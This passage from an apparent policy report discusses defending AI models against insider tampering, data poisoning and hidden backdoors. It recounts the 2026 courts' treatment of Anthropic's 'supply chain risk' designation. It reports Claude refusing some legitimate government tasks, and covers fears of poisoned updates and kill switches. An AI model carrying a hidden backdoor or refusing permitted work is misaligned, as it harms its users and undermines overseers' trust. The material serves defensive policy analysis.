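The second proposal is a voluntary NIST standard covering both theft and tampering. It would start with protections at RAND's level 3 and add levels 4 and 5 as the technology matures. It would also cover deployment, including ways to prove to users which model and system prompt they are getting.

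Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. Developers already share some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the government does not take part. Banerjee and Aarne think antitrust law may not protect companies that exchange details of data poisoning, so they want an explicit exemption.

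Finally, government research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and using untrusted models safely. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a San Francisco Bay Area office and part-time posts, because many of the best researchers won't move to the East Coast or leave their jobs.

### Cost, slower research and staff surveillance

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of the safeguards they recommend for developers would reduce productivity, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. A full record of every training step would be expensive to store, but checking a model's hash as it downloads takes almost no effort. A developer could adopt the easy checks now and start keeping full training records when storing them becomes practical.

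Requiring a second person to approve every small experiment could slow research badly. A more practical rule would apply only to changes that can reach a released model, including changes to shared data and code. That would still cause some delay, and a company that adopted the rule alone might fall behind its competitors. Common standards or conditions in government contracts would spread the burden more evenly.

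Some restrictions could weaken security. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on data filters between separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and give a few people unusual power, because somebody still has to know how the parts fit together.

Employees may reasonably object to software that reads their messages for signs of disloyalty, even if they accept a log of who changed a dataset. Broad surveillance could also deter whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that an executive has ordered a secret loyalty built into a model. Developers can reduce this problem by monitoring changes to models and data rather than employees' private lives.

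Executives are difficult to guard against. A chief executive who manages both approvers can pressure them, and one who controls the logs can hide the result. At least one approver would need to be independent of the executive, and someone outside the executive's control would need to hold a copy of the logs. Even tamper-proof logs are useful only if someone who is free to object reads them.

### Could Anthropic alter a model the Pentagon was using?

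Two courts considered the question of a vendor's access in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, now also called the Department of War. The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

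In an internal memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems, or see what users typed. According to the evidence, the model's weights stayed fixed. To change them, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving.

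These facts depend on how the department runs Claude. A customer who uses a developer's own service has much less protection, because the developer can change the model, the system prompt or the router without the customer's approval.

The government's argument then changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that it feared Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version, and that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

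That is a more plausible way to tamper with a model, but the risk applies to every supplier. Judge Rita Lin noted that many defence technology vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued that Anthropic was different because the government did not trust the company, partly because of its public criticism of the department.

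Lin also found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing before deployment would be insufficient. The department tests a new model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. These tests can miss a backdoor, but the department can try its own staff, projects and documents as possible triggers. This is not evidence that Anthropic had planted anything.

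On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

### The appeals court's broader definition

The second law led to a different result. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic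 in court, fears that the ruling lets the government use security law to force contract terms on suppliers.

The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, and said these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin had treated one such case as a minor problem. In that case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

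The judges looked beyond the deployed model when they considered the question of a "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different", so it hardly mattered which version the court considered.

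The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's influence over future versions, together with the restrictions it openly imposed, amounted to a risk the law covers. Neither court's reasoning depended on Anthropic being able to change a model already in use. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the law is meant for deliberate, deceptive subversion, not for a contractor that honestly enforces its terms.

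Under the majority's reading, a supplier can count as a risk because of limits it has fully disclosed, so a buyer can't infer from this label that a model has a backdoor.

The appeals ruling left the second designation in place. Anthropic filed a petition on 13 October. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.
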